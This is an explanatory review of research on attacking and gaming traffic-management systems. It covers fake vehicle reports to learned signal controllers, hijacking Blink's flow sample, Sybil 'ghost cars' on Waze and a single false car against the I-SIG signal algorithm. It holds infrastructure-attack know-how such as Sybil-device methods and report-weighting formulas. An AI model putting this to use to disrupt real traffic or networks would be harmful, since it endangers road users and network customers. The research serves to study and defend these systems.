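# Attacks on and gaming of traffic-management systems that learn from past data

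## How traffic systems learn from past data, and who can interfere with them

Traffic management divides the limited capacity of a road or computer network among everyone who wants to use it at once. On the internet, a congestion controller, a program on the sending computer, sets how fast to send data. Traffic engineering splits a network's traffic over its paths. A video service's bitrate algorithm sets the picture quality of each short chunk of video. On the road, a signal controller sets which streams of vehicles get a green light and for how long, and a route-advice service, such as a navigation app, chooses a route for each driver.

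Engineers have written the rules for managing traffic by hand for decades, and mostly still do. Cubic, a widely deployed congestion controller, sends data faster until packets are lost, then slows down. A fixed-time traffic signal repeats a timetable regardless of what is on the road, while an actuated signal extends or ends a green light when a detector registers vehicles. A learned controller is a program whose rule came from data or from trial and error.

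Learned signal controllers are attractive because they can shorten waits. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) simulated a real junction in Cologne, where vehicles waited 5.3 seconds on average under a learned controller and 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable. That comparison probably overstates the learned controller's advantage, because actuated signals are the prevailing practice on real streets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) criticizes the whole field for benchmarking against fixed timetables too often.

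### The control loop

Every ten seconds, the Cologne controller receives the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time for each of eight lanes. It then picks one of eight sets of non-conflicting green lights. The lights change, the simulated vehicles move, and the software scores the result by how far queues and waiting times have fallen since the last decision. The loop therefore has four steps: measuring, deciding, acting and recording what happened. Sometimes there is a fifth, retraining, in which engineers or an automatic process use the records to adjust the rule for picking lights.

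Congestion controllers run the same loop far faster. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents a test framework in which the controller reads signals such as packet loss and round-trip time, the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. The controller then adjusts the congestion window, which caps how much unacknowledged data can be in transit at once.

Many of the learned controllers in the attack literature are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) describes training a neural network to set sending rates by letting it interact with a simulated network, rewarding it for throughput, and penalising it for delay and loss. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy. In a neural network, the policy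 consists of adjustable numbers called weights, often many thousands of them, which together turn measurements into a choice of action. Engineers did not write this rule themselves, so they cannot look up why, for example, it gives a green light to twelve cars on the north side but not to eleven.

Some of the measurements come from cameras and detectors in the road. Others come from vehicle-to-infrastructure messages, which are short radio messages from a vehicle to roadside equipment giving the vehicle's location and what it is doing. Detroit is piloting one everyday use, in which fire and ambulance vehicles communicate with the signals before they reach the junction (CBS News, *Pilot program launched in Detroit to help first responders get through traffic*, 2026). In the Cologne simulation, all sixteen numbers came from these messages, so anyone able to send a message the junction accepts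 could change the controller's input without tampering with the controller itself.

### Frozen, history-reading and retraining systems

What an outsider can do to a learned controller depends a good deal on how the controller uses the past.

Engineers can train a model once and then freeze its weights. Saleh and colleagues did this with the Cologne controller, finishing its training before their attack began. An attacker can't change the past traffic data the controller learned from, and can only falsify the data it receives now. When the false data stops, the controller returns to its old behaviour, though any queues it has caused will take longer to clear.

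Other systems take recent history as part of their input. This is common in traffic engineering, because the operator has to choose how to split traffic before it arrives. The usual record is a demand matrix, a table of how much traffic each origin sends to each destination in a given interval. One entry might be 40 gigabits per second from London to Frankfurt over the last five minutes. *ReWeave* (2025) describes a five-layer neural network that takes in past demand matrices D_1, …, D_{t−1} and outputs the share of traffic for each path, R_t(D_1, …, D_{t−1}). It is trained to minimize the load on the busiest link under the demand D_t that actually follows.

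If somebody sends an odd burst of traffic through such a network at two o'clock, its weights don't change. The splits at ten past two may still be different, because the burst is now in the recent record that the model takes as input, and the effect will last until those intervals drop out of that record.

If the operator also retrains on new data, the burst can affect the model's weights. It may then influence decisions long after it ends, at least until later data outweigh it. Video streaming is a natural setting for this. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) describe streaming 14.2 years of video to 56,000 users of Puffer, a Stanford service, over eight months and logging how playback went. The team also trained its own bitrate algorithm, Fugu, on data from the live service. Viewers of such a service contribute to its training data, whether or not they think about it.

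### Evasion, poisoning and gaming

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning partly by when they happen. Evasion happens while a trained system is running, when an attacker shapes the inputs so that the system makes a wrong decision. A driver who brakes for a speed camera and accelerates again once past it does something similar. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker manipulates the data that engineers use to train or retrain the system. For example, if a council set its signal timings from a single week of vehicle counts, residents could get a longer green light for years by spending that week driving round the block over the counter.

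Under these definitions, the same packets in the two o'clock burst are evasion if the model only takes them as input and poisoning if it later trains on them.

Gaming can fall on either side of this distinction because the word describes a motive. It means manipulating a system to gain a private advantage, such as a shorter wait, rather than to cause damage. A motorist who faked an ambulance's message to get a green light would be gaming the signal, even if the effect on other drivers was similar to sabotage.

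People also adapt to signals in ways the designers want. *Some US cities have begun rewarding careful drivers with fewer red lights* (McMurray, 2026) reports that some lights in Albuquerque and Portland, Oregon, now rest on red and turn green much earlier for drivers who approach at or below the speed limit. At the first junction Portland tested, average speed fell from 39 to 30 miles per hour. The rule is hand-written and nobody is cheating, but drivers worked out how the signal responds and changed their behaviour to suit, which a would-be manipulator also has to do first.

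### The general form of an attack

One formula covers most of the published attacks:

maximise J(x + d) over all d in C

Here x is the unaltered input, such as the true queue lengths, and d is the attacker's change to it. J measures the harm or private gain that results when the controller acts on x + d. C is the feasible set, which contains all the changes this attacker could make.

Saleh and colleagues use two versions of J and keep the rest of the attack the same. For disruption, J is the negative logarithm of the probability that the controller makes the choice it would have made on the honest report, so J grows as that choice becomes less likely. For queue-jumping, J is the logarithm of the total probability of all the light settings that serve the attacker's own approach to the junction. The attacker cannot see inside the real controller, so they compute J on a surrogate model, a copy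 trained on the controller's observed behaviour.

The formula needs adapting in places. In poisoning, d is a change to the training data, so the attacker has to score the controller trained on the altered data, which is much harder to calculate. Time also complicates the choice of d, because a green light now alters the queues ten seconds from now, and the best change at this moment may be a poor one over the next hour. Saleh and colleagues maximise J one decision at a time and accept that the attack may do less damage overall. Chen and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to train an adversary to find damaging sequences of changes, and they limit how large and how abrupt those changes may be.

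The argument over how dangerous these attacks are is mostly about what changes an attacker can make to the data. Research on image recognition usually lets the attacker adjust every pixel slightly, up or down, because the result is still a valid image. Attacks on traffic systems are more constrained. In a network, packets must still arrive for the connection to work. Someone on the path can increase the measured round-trip time by holding a packet back, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the link allows. On the road, someone who controls the reports from one approach to an intersection can add phantom cars, but cannot erase real ones or change the reports from other approaches.

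In the Cologne simulation, C therefore contains only increases in the queue lengths of the attacker's own two lanes, up to a fixed number of vehicles per lane. With a cap of ten vehicles per lane and full access to the controller's weights, an attacker who kept to these limits raised the average wait from about 5 seconds to 17. An attacker who could change any of the sixteen numbers in either direction raised it to 56. More than three quarters of the added delay in the second case came from allowing changes that nobody at the roadside could make.

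A realizable attack is one that an attacker could carry out in the real world, and whether a published attack qualifies is often debatable. Saleh and colleagues assume that their attacker controls the combined report for a whole approach. That could mean one compromised reporting device or several Sybil devices, which are invented vehicles run by a single party. They do not claim that one properly authenticated car could pass itself off as ten. In one of Chen and colleagues' two tests, the adversary directly overwrites the delay measurement inside the sending computer. They present this as a sensitivity test, not as a model of what a realistic attacker could do.

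### Where attackers stand and what they know

*(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three levels of attacker privilege in computer networks. A host-level attacker controls one or more computers at the edge of the network and can shape or inject the traffic they send. An attacker on the path has intercepted a link and can record, alter, drop or delay whatever crosses it, but cannot break encryption. An operator-level attacker controls the whole network, including its configuration, perhaps after tricking a legitimate operator into giving up a password. The rough equivalents on the road are someone who controls a single vehicle or roadside transmitter, someone who can tamper with messages on their way to the signal, and someone in the control room.

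Attackers can also break in through faulty software, but that is a separate problem because the flaws exist whether or not the system learns from data. Gao and Liu (2026), in *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, ran the software of three signal controllers in test environments and found 17 security-relevant flaws, whose effects included green lights for conflicting movements.

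How much an attacker knows about a system is separate from how much access they have to it. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box when the attacker has little or none, and gray-box for the range in between. Meier and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything except secrets such as cryptographic keys. This is the standard cautious assumption in security, on the grounds that a defence will not last if it relies on attackers not knowing how the system works. A successful white-box attack is therefore evidence about the worst case, not about what someone with little knowledge of the system could do.

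An attacker may know the controller's rule but not the current state of the traffic, or the reverse. Someone with a leaked copy of the software may have no idea how long the queue is on the next street. The roadside attacker in the Cologne simulation has no access to the weights, but knows four of the sixteen numbers (those for the attacker's own two lanes) and can see which lights are green.

### Where learned control is in use

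Google Research's *Green Light* is the largest road deployment with public figures. It models traffic at junctions from Google Maps driving trends and recommends changes to signal timings. It covered 18 cities in May 2025, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). It now covers more than 100, with up to 47 million car rides a month through the junctions involved. City engineers review and approve the recommendations before any signal timings change.

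Other systems control the signals directly. In Beijing's Haidian district, an AI system runs the signals at 19 junctions and lengthens a green by 1 to 15 seconds when traffic backs up. After it went live, vehicle speeds rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19% at 13 of the junctions, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). The Israeli company NoTraffic also adjusts signals automatically, but its system works mainly from live cameras and radar and relies less on predictions from past traffic, according to i24NEWS's *Can AI put an end to traffic jams?* (2026). An attacker would have to fool the cameras or the radar. In Australia, a first trial is planned for later in the year at a single junction north of Brisbane, according to Mirjalili's *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you* (2026).

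Deployment is patchier on computer networks. When Meta released a research platform for learned congestion control, it knew of no reinforcement-learning system for this task that had reached production. A learned system for real-time video has since come close to production. Microsoft Teams tested a learned bandwidth estimator, which judges how much data a call's connection can carry, on more than 25 million live calls over two weeks. The share of rated calls that users marked as poor fell by 11.41%, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation for Quality of Experience Optimization in Real-Time Video Communication* (2025), although the measured video quality barely changed.

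Machine learning has made less progress in choosing paths across a whole network. In *Towards AI/ML-Driven Network Traffic Engineering*, Alam, Kolar and Thottan (2024) of Amazon Web Services called the record of automated action by machine learning in networking "arguably underwhelming". They found that models commonly raise alerts or make local decisions, but do not commonly route traffic across a large operational network. One reason they give is that a small local change, such as congestion on a single link, can shift traffic everywhere else, which makes such a network hard to learn. An attacker might take an interest in such a network for the same reason.

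### Three views of the danger

Researchers disagree about where the main weakness lies. Meier and colleagues place it in any control driven by traffic, whether learned or hand-written, because anyone who can send packets can try to manipulate a network that responds to them. Saleh and colleagues place it in the channel of unverified reports and consider the policy that acts on those reports much less important. Chen and colleagues support a third view, that learned controllers are no weaker than the hand-written ones they would replace. In their emulated networks, learned congestion controllers generally lost less performance under adversarial conditions than hand-written ones did.

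## The view that traffic-driven control gives outsiders a way in

In the 1960s, telephone exchanges responded to audible control tones sent over the same line as the conversation. People built "blue boxes", small devices that reproduced the tones, and used them to make free long-distance calls. The phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, a change from in-band to out-of-band signalling. After that, the exchange carried any tone a caller played into the handset only as sound.

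Meier and colleagues argue that network researchers are now reversing that change. Routers traditionally decide where to send packets by exchanging messages with one another, and the user packets they carry don't affect the decision. An outsider who wants to change a route must first get into that exchange. Attackers have done so, for example by announcing false routes through BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach. But few people have access to a router that runs BGP.

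When a network keeps control signals separate from user traffic, its routers can go on sending traffic into a dead end for hundreds of seconds after a failure, and they may fill one path while a much better one is idle. Problems show up much sooner in the traffic itself, so researchers have designed systems that monitor it and react directly. In these systems, user traffic again acts as a control signal. An attacker needs no software flaw or stolen password, because the system is supposed to accept the attacker's packets. One decision often covers everyone's traffic to a destination, so the damage can be far out of proportion to the traffic the attacker sends.

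The telephone history fits routing better than congestion control. Senders using TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, have set their speed by watching their own packets since the 1980s, so congestion control was never separate from the traffic it manages.

### Blink: faking a failed path

The most detailed of the three attacks targets Blink, and two of Blink's designers helped develop the attack. *Blink* (Holterbach, Costa Molero and colleagues, 2019) is designed to detect failed paths from traffic alone. When a path fails, acknowledgements stop arriving and senders retransmit their packets. Blink runs inside a programmable router and monitors 64 flows, each the packets of one connection, for every block of destination addresses. If half of the 64 are retransmitting, it treats the path as failed and sends all traffic for that block through a different neighbouring router.

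An attacker can easily fake a retransmission by sending the same packet again, but getting into the sample takes longer. Blink keeps 64 cells, each holding one flow at a time, and a hash of a flow's addresses and port numbers determines which cell it can occupy. A cell becomes free when its flow ends or sends no packets for two seconds. Blink also empties all the cells every 8.5 minutes.

The attacker's share of the sample grows because legitimate flows keep leaving it, while the attacker's flows never end or go quiet.

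The speed of this is easy to work out. Let q be the share of flows that belong to the attacker, and tR the average time a legitimate flow keeps its cell. In t seconds a cell changes hands about t/tR times, and each newcomer is legitimate with probability 1 − q. The attacker has failed to take the cell only if every newcomer was legitimate, which has probability (1 − q)^(t/tR). So the probability that the attacker holds a given cell after t seconds is

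p = 1 − (1 − q)^(t/tR)

If the cells behave independently, the number in the attacker's hands follows a binomial distribution with mean 64p.

Meier and colleagues take q = 0.0525 and tR = 8.37 seconds, the second figure from a recording of real internet traffic. In the 510 seconds between resets, a cell receives a new flow about 61 times. The chance that all 61 flows are legitimate is 0.9475^61, or about 0.04, so p is about 0.96. The attacker can expect to hold 62 of the 64 cells by the end and needs only 32.

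The paper's average time to capture those 32 cells does not match its formula. Setting p to one half gives t = 8.37 × ln 2 / −ln 0.9475, which is about 108 seconds. The paper gives an average of 172 seconds for the same q and tR, and does not explain the difference. The formula predicts 43 captured cells by 172 seconds. That time is also too long to be a cautious estimate that allows for bad luck, since by the formula about 19 attempts in 20 would have reached 32 cells by 140 seconds.

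They also ran Blink in Mininet, which emulates a whole network on one computer, with 2,000 legitimate flows and 105 malicious ones. Over 50 runs, the attacker typically held half the sample after about 200 seconds. Hashing probably explains part of the gap between this result and the formula. A flow always lands in the same cell, so if 105 malicious flows scatter at random over 64 cells, about 12 cells receive none and the attacker can't capture them. Allowing for this moves the predicted halfway point to roughly 150 seconds, which leaves some of the delay unexplained. The attack works on any of these figures, because even 200 seconds is well within the 510 available.

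Once half the sample is malicious, the attacker makes those flows retransmit and Blink moves the traffic, possibly onto a path where the attacker can read or drop it. One machine would struggle to send five per cent of the traffic to a popular destination, but Meier and colleagues think a small botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one person's control, could do it.

Pathak, Harish and colleagues (2024), a separate group, later tested the idea on more realistic traffic in *Anomaly Detection in In-Network Fast ReRoute Systems*. They mixed attack flows into one-minute recordings of real internet traffic. A sudden burst failed, even with 32% as many attack flows as legitimate ones, because Blink takes new flows into its sample slowly. Adding three flows a second worked. For one block of addresses, 144 flows triggered a false reroute in under 50 seconds.

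Those 144 flows are about 1% of the legitimate flows in the recording, but that percentage probably doesn't measure the same thing as the 5.25% for the other attack. A one-minute recording includes many short connections that were never open at the same moment, so the attacker's share of the flows open at any one time was likely well above 1%. The attack also got easier as the network got worse. Where congestion or loss was already causing 12 to 14% of flows to retransmit, the attacker needed only about 0.2%.

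Pathak and colleagues similarly attacked RouteScout, which splits outgoing traffic among several paths according to their average delay. It measures delay from the handshake that opens each TCP connection, and cannot distinguish genuine handshakes from fake ones. Repeated batches of fake handshakes with twice the usual delay changed the traffic split for all ten address blocks tested, and no batch was larger than 2% of the genuine handshakes. In both cases, the attacker knows how the system works, which is realistic because the designers published their code.

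### Pytheas: outvoting the other viewers

*Pytheas* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for improving the quality of internet services such as video streaming. The system groups similar sessions, such as those of viewers with the same internet provider in the same city. Each viewer's player reports its playback quality. The system mostly gives the group whatever has worked best so far, but keeps trying alternatives in case conditions have changed.

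Because decisions apply to whole groups, each viewer's report affects the others in the group. If a botnet's machines in a group all report poor playback, the system may lower the picture quality for everyone in that group. Finding out who is in a group is not hard, since membership usually depends on things like location and network address.

Meier and colleagues do not measure how many false reports this would take, but a simple example gives a rough idea. Suppose the system averaged scores out of five, and honest viewers gave one server 4.5 and another 4.0. Attackers who scored the better server at 1 would reverse the order once they made up more than a seventh of those reporting on it. If the honest scores were 4.1 and 4.0, about 3% would be enough. So groups are easiest to sway when the alternatives are nearly as good, which is also when swaying them does the least harm to each viewer.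 Attackers could still do damage by sending several groups to the same server at once.

Someone who controls a link can also attack the system without false reports. They slow down the traffic from one server to some of the viewers, whose players then accurately report bad service. The system moves the whole group to another server, which may overload. Checking that every report came from a real viewer would not help, because the reports in this attack all come from real viewers.

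The effects may also last longer than the attack. Google found that people who experienced slow search results searched less, and continued to search less after the speed returned to normal.

### PCC: spoiling the experiment

PCC is a congestion controller that finds its sending rate by experiment. It tries a rate slightly above the current one and a rate slightly below, scores each by a formula that combines throughput and loss, and moves toward the rate with the better score. If the scores are too close to show which rate is better, it repeats the test with a wider gap, up to 5% above and below the current rate.

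An attacker on the path who knows the scoring formula can drop just enough packets during each trial to make the two scores about equal. PCC then never finds a better direction, so it widens the gap between its trial rates to the maximum and keeps it there. A connection that should settle at 100 megabits per second keeps swinging between 95 and 105.

This is a nuisance for one connection. Meier and colleagues are more concerned about an attacker who does it to many connections with the same destination, which could produce large swings in traffic there. A hundred connections of 10 megabits per second each would swing by 50 megabits per second in total if they rose and fell together, but their movements would mostly cancel out if they varied independently. Meier and colleagues base their argument on PCC's design and give no measurements, so they leave open whether an attacker could keep the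 connections synchronized.

The PCC attack also supports the overall argument less well than the Blink attack, because its attacker has to control a link, and anyone who can drop packets on a link can already slow the connections that cross it. The Blink attacker needs only some computers with an internet connection, which is what justifies the comparison with blue boxes. As a general remedy for all three, the paper proposes an external supervisor that checks whether the signals are plausible and limits what the system may do.

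### Ordinary subscribers on a 5G network

Trained models in mobile networks may have the same weakness. A network has to divide limited radio capacity among many devices, and almost anyone can join by buying a subscription.

*Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022) defines a "myopic" attacker, who can observe only their own devices. The attacker owns one or more phones with valid subscriptions and can make them behave in any way. They have a rough idea of which measurements the network's model uses, perhaps from reading research papers, but they don't know the model or its training data. They also can't see the model's output or infer it from the service they receive, because the network combines the prediction with information about everyone else before it acts. They therefore have to guess which changes in their phones' behavior might do harm.

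This attacker has to guess blindly, which makes it weaker than the usual black-box attacker, who can submit inputs and see the outputs. No operator had a learned 5G system available for such research, so to test whether blind guessing is good enough, the team rebuilt six published prototypes and attacked them offline, using a mixture of recorded and simulated data. The attacks affected five of the six.

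The results were uneven. One model sorted connections into active use and background activity so that the network could give active users priority. When the attacker padded the traffic of six devices with extra packets and junk data, the model's accuracy fell sharply for three of them and only slightly for the other three. Another model estimated the quality of each phone's radio connection. Extra packets alone, or extra bytes alone, did not affect its estimates, but false signal-strength readings made them much worse.

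False reports had more effect on a model that predicted connection quality from the last 30 reports and continually updated itself. Ten false reports among roughly 600, sent one a minute, caused errors that accumulated because each false value stayed in the model's recent history.

In a simulation of 20 phones and four base stations, a neural network divided transmission power among the phones according to their positions. One phone reported that it was further from its base station than it really was. It gained about 3% in spectral efficiency, a measure of how much data a given slice of radio spectrum carries, while the other phones in its cell lost between 3% and 20%. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the neural network allocated power correctly for the positions it received, one of which was false.

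The sixth system was immune. It also assigned users to different classes of service, but the operator set the inputs that determined the class, such as the permitted packet delay. Subscribers could influence only the hour and day on which they used the network, and no combination of the two changed the model's decision.

Several mobile operators told the team that the attacks were feasible and worth taking into account. This is some evidence that the attacks are realistic, though a deployed system would have different training data and perhaps extra checks that the prototypes lacked. The team considers the threat serious only if the network is open to new devices, uses machine learning, and has an operator that has promised customers a detailed level of service, so that poor performance costs the operator money. A private company network might meet the last two conditions but be closed to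 new devices.

### Newer networks and other ways in

More recent work on mobile networks has focused on Open RAN, an architecture that lets operators run third-party control apps on the equipment that manages radio connections. One such app steers traffic by moving phones with poor service to a better cell. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, describes an attack on this app as a risk scenario, without testing it experimentally. The attack closely resembles the one on Pytheas. A botnet of phones submits manipulated traffic and service-quality data, which the app then uses to decide where to move phones.

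Many Open RAN experiments give the attacker more access than a subscriber has. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Shah (2025) treats third-party apps' access to network data, which older equipment did not share, as the weakness. *Rogue Cell* (2025), which attacks the traffic-steering app itself, lists earlier attacks in which phones flood the network with traffic and others in which a malicious app feeds a model altered data. The second kind gives operators a reason to be careful about whose apps they install, but it shows little about what an outsider with a phone can do.

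*Securing In-Network Traffic Control Systems with P4Auth* (Ranjitha, Panna and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for wired networks, between attackers who send misleading traffic and attackers who tamper with the messages that switches and their controllers exchange. In the load-balancing system HULA, for example, switches exchange messages reporting how busy each path is. An attacker who changes a reported figure from 50% to 10% draws traffic onto a path that is already busy. P4Auth attaches a cryptographic code to each message so that the receiving switch can detect the change.

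Authentication protects the separate control channel, which evidently needs it. When the team scanned SONiC, an open-source operating system for network switches, they found 139 known vulnerabilities rated high or critical, and upgrades would fix only 79 of them. Out-of-band signalling is therefore less safe than the telephone comparison might suggest. But authentication does not stop the attack on Blink, because a packet retransmitted by a real computer is genuine even when the attacker is lying about why they sent it.

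Researchers have also raised concerns about bad inputs to newer controllers. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of data in Open RAN, warns that manipulated training or live data can lead the network's controllers to issue harmful decisions. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (2026) presents LENS, a program that searches for valid, realistic inputs on which a large language model manages a network badly. LENS needs no knowledge of how the model works, but it must run the model repeatedly and score each decision. An operator can do this before deployment, but an outsider usually can't without a copy of the controller.

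### Data-driven does not mean learned

The three original attacks may be weak evidence about learned controllers, because the systems they target are mostly not learned. Blink's designers chose its sample size and threshold by hand, and nothing in it is trained. PCC adapts its sending rate to what it observes, but it does so by a fixed procedure. Pytheas comes closest to a learned system, since it discovers by trial and error what works for each group. Even so, *Pytheas* presents this live experimentation as an alternative to prediction models, which it criticizes for reacting poorly to sudden changes.

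Meier and colleagues would not dispute this, since their argument also covers hand-written systems. They warn that neural networks inside routers would be particularly exposed, because anyone on the internet could send them inputs, but none of their three cases tests that claim.

Another paper from the same year, *The Adversarial Machine Learning Conundrum*, does test trained models, though not ones that steer traffic. Usama, Qadir and colleagues (2019) attacked neural networks and support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) trained to detect intrusions and to recognize types of traffic. They assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the models. They left for future work attacks on the parts of a network that make control decisions.

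The 5G study therefore provides the best evidence here that the argument also applies to trained models, but it suggests that training is often not what makes a system vulnerable. The power-allocation network failed because it relied on the position a phone reported, and a handwritten formula using the same inputs would have failed in the same way. The system that resisted every attack was also a neural network, and it was safe from subscribers because they could not change the inputs that mattered.

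## The view that unverified reports are the weak point

In the 5G study, one phone's false position was enough to mislead the power-allocation network, and unverified reports may be the general problem. If controllers fail mainly because they act on false reports of position, speed, queues or service quality, engineers should start by checking those reports, and the choice of algorithm matters much less.

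This view has better field evidence than its rivals because researchers have tested it on live navigation apps with millions of users.

### Ghost cars on Waze

Waze estimates traffic from the positions that its users' phones send, and it reroutes drivers when their road looks congested. It had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013. Waze had no reliable way to check that a phone was where it reported being, or even that the sender was a phone.

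Students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, had a working attack on Waze by March 2014, according to Technion (2014). *Exploiting Social Navigation* describes how Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues ran the ordinary Waze app on emulated phones and gave it invented GPS positions on the university campus. Parking the invented cars on a road had no effect, perhaps because people often open the app before they set off. Driving them slowly had no effect either, because campus traffic is always slow and Waze seemed to show a jam only where vehicles were moving much more slowly than before. The fake reports therefore had to change the road's recorded normal speed before they could create a jam.

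After that, 15 invented cars were enough to make Waze switch its recommendation from a route of 1.5 kilometres and 3 minutes to one of 1.6 kilometres and 4 minutes. The false jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the cars stopped. The team had staggered the cars' starts and varied their movements to make them look human-driven, but the attack also worked without these disguises.

They chose the campus because it was small and fairly closed off. It also had many genuine Waze users, which makes the result more convincing but means the choice of site was less effective as a precaution.

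Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), a group based mainly at the University of California, Santa Barbara, were more careful and worked on a larger scale. For *Ghost Riders*, they ran tests on rural roads in the early hours of the morning, with approval from their university's ethics board. They scanned constantly for other Waze users within miles of the site and abandoned two tests when real drivers came near.

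The researchers replaced the emulated phones with small scripts, which let one modest server run 1,000 Sybil devices at once using 2% of its processing power. One night they sent all 1,000 slowly along a secluded highway in Texas. Waze showed congestion after five minutes and kept showing it for the rest of the hour-long test. A single fake car was enough on an empty road, and this held on 18 other roads in five US states and British Columbia. The team could also place fake accidents and roadworks on the Waze map. Google Maps displayed these without verifying them, although it did not pick up the false congestion.

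An empty road is an easy target, so the team also tested what happens when other drivers contradict the false reports. They ran a slow group and a fast group of invented cars past the same point and worked out how Waze combined the two:

S = (S_maj × N_maj + S_avg × N_min) / (N_maj + N_min)

S is the speed Waze shows. N_maj and N_min are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, S_maj is the speed of the larger group, and S_avg is the ordinary average speed of all the cars.

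Suppose honest drivers are doing 65 miles per hour on a highway and invented cars are doing 10. Waze marked a highway as congested below 40. If a third of the cars are invented, the formula gives 59 miles per hour, which is above the threshold and closer to the true speed than the plain average of 47. If two thirds are invented, it gives 16, compared with a plain average of 28. The rule therefore protects drivers against a few bad reports but is less accurate than a plain average once most reports are bad. It is sensible if each report takes effort to produce, but a single server could produce a thousand.

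The tests also used scripts to simulate the honest drivers, and never simulated many of them. Both studies had good reason not to divert real drivers on a busy road, but as a result neither measured how a false jam affects real traffic.

A Google Maps error in September 2026 gives some idea of how much damage false road data can do. The app showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open, and sent drivers down a single-track country road. Loupia (2026) reports in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* that the resulting jams trapped residents of three Perthshire villages. deCourville (2026), in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*, attributes the error to a software glitch, so the incident doesn't show how easily an attacker could plant false data.

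### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert published a video of a handcart full of phones wheeled around Berlin, including past Google's office. On Google Maps, the streets turned from green to red. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) gives details from a later interview. Each of the 99 phones had its own SIM card and was using Maps to navigate. The trick worked only while the cart was moving and the street was otherwise empty. If a single vehicle drove past at normal speed, Maps showed normal traffic again.

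This is an artist's account, not a controlled experiment, but Google didn't dispute it. A spokesperson told 9to5Google that Google does treat a large number of devices running Maps in one place as proof of a jam. The company said it enjoyed seeing people use Maps creatively. In a statement quoted by Digital Trends, it added that it hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon", although Maps could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries, including India, Indonesia and Egypt.

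One passing car outweighed 99 phones, which could not happen under the formula that Wang and colleagues inferred for Waze. Google has not explained why, but a likely reason is that nobody can drive at normal speed through a real jam, so one fast car is strong evidence against any number of slow phones. If so, a service can get a good deal of protection from how it combines reports, even when it can't verify any of them.

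### What the services have changed

Wang and colleagues tried to alert Waze before they first wrote up their work in November 2014. They had also found that an attacker could use Sybil devices to track individual Waze users, and most of Waze's later changes addressed this. From October 2015 the app sent positions only while the user was driving, which cut the location data available to an attacker by a factor of nearly ten. After press coverage in April 2016, Waze disguised the format of the app's messages, but the researchers decoded the new format within a day. Waze later removed the details that let someone recognise the same user across trips.

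Only one of the changes made fake cars harder to create. Waze began to require verification by text message, but the team got a Sybil device past that check too.

Google Maps now asks other drivers to confirm a reported crash or obstacle, and a report that nobody confirms normally expires. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes a fault in October 2026 that left old reports on the map for hours or even days. Confirmation by other users is a real check on a lone prankster, but according to both Waze studies it is a weak one against somebody with several accounts, because the other accounts can confirm the report.

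### One false car at a hand-written signal

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, studied false reports to I-SIG, which sets traffic lights directly, whereas navigation apps only advise drivers. The system, sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, uses radio messages in which vehicles report their position and speed. It reduced total delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions in Arizona and California.

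Engineers wrote I-SIG's control algorithm by hand. It looks for the signal plan that minimizes total delay for all approaching vehicles, usually more than 100. One false car should change that total very little.

It makes a large difference because the developers limited each plan to two stages to save computing time. Each stage gives a green light to half of the movements at the junction, such as the north-south traffic and its left turns, so each movement gets only one green per plan. The roadside computer has about five to seven seconds to finish a plan, and planning three stages took it more than three seconds, which the developers considered too risky.

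A short plan may not have room for every vehicle, so the algorithm finds the plans that leave the fewest vehicles unserved and then chooses the one with the least delay.

An attacker could park at a nearby petrol station and broadcast a message that places their car on the approach road, still some way off. The algorithm calculates that this car will reach the junction in perhaps 35 seconds, well after the last real vehicle in that stream. The plan has only one green for that movement, so the algorithm can either hold it until the late car arrives or leave the car unserved. It ranks an unserved car as worse than any amount of delay, so it holds the green, up to the maximum the signal allows, while real drivers on the other roads wait. If the maximum is too short, the algorithm also lengthens the earlier greens so that this one starts later.

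Chen, Yin and colleagues call this the last-vehicle advantage. They tested it in simulation on 873 snapshots of traffic, trying every false position and speed to find the most harmful combination. A single false car increased total delay in 99.9% of the snapshots, by 68.1% on average. They conclude that the attack causes 23.4% more delay than if the city had never installed I-SIG. That figure combines the simulated increase with the 26.6% reduction in delay from the road tests at different junctions, so it is only a rough guide.

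They also simulated an hour of continuous attack at a real junction near the University of Michigan, using traffic counts from their own video recordings. When every vehicle was equipped to send messages, the attack increased total delay across all vehicles by 66.7%, from about 28.5 hours to 47.5 hours.

The same simulations show how much depends on the algorithm. The team repeated them with plans of five stages, which give the algorithm a second chance to serve a late car, and with only some of the vehicles equipped:

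| Share of vehicles sending messages | Extra delay, two-stage plans | Extra delay, five-stage plans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

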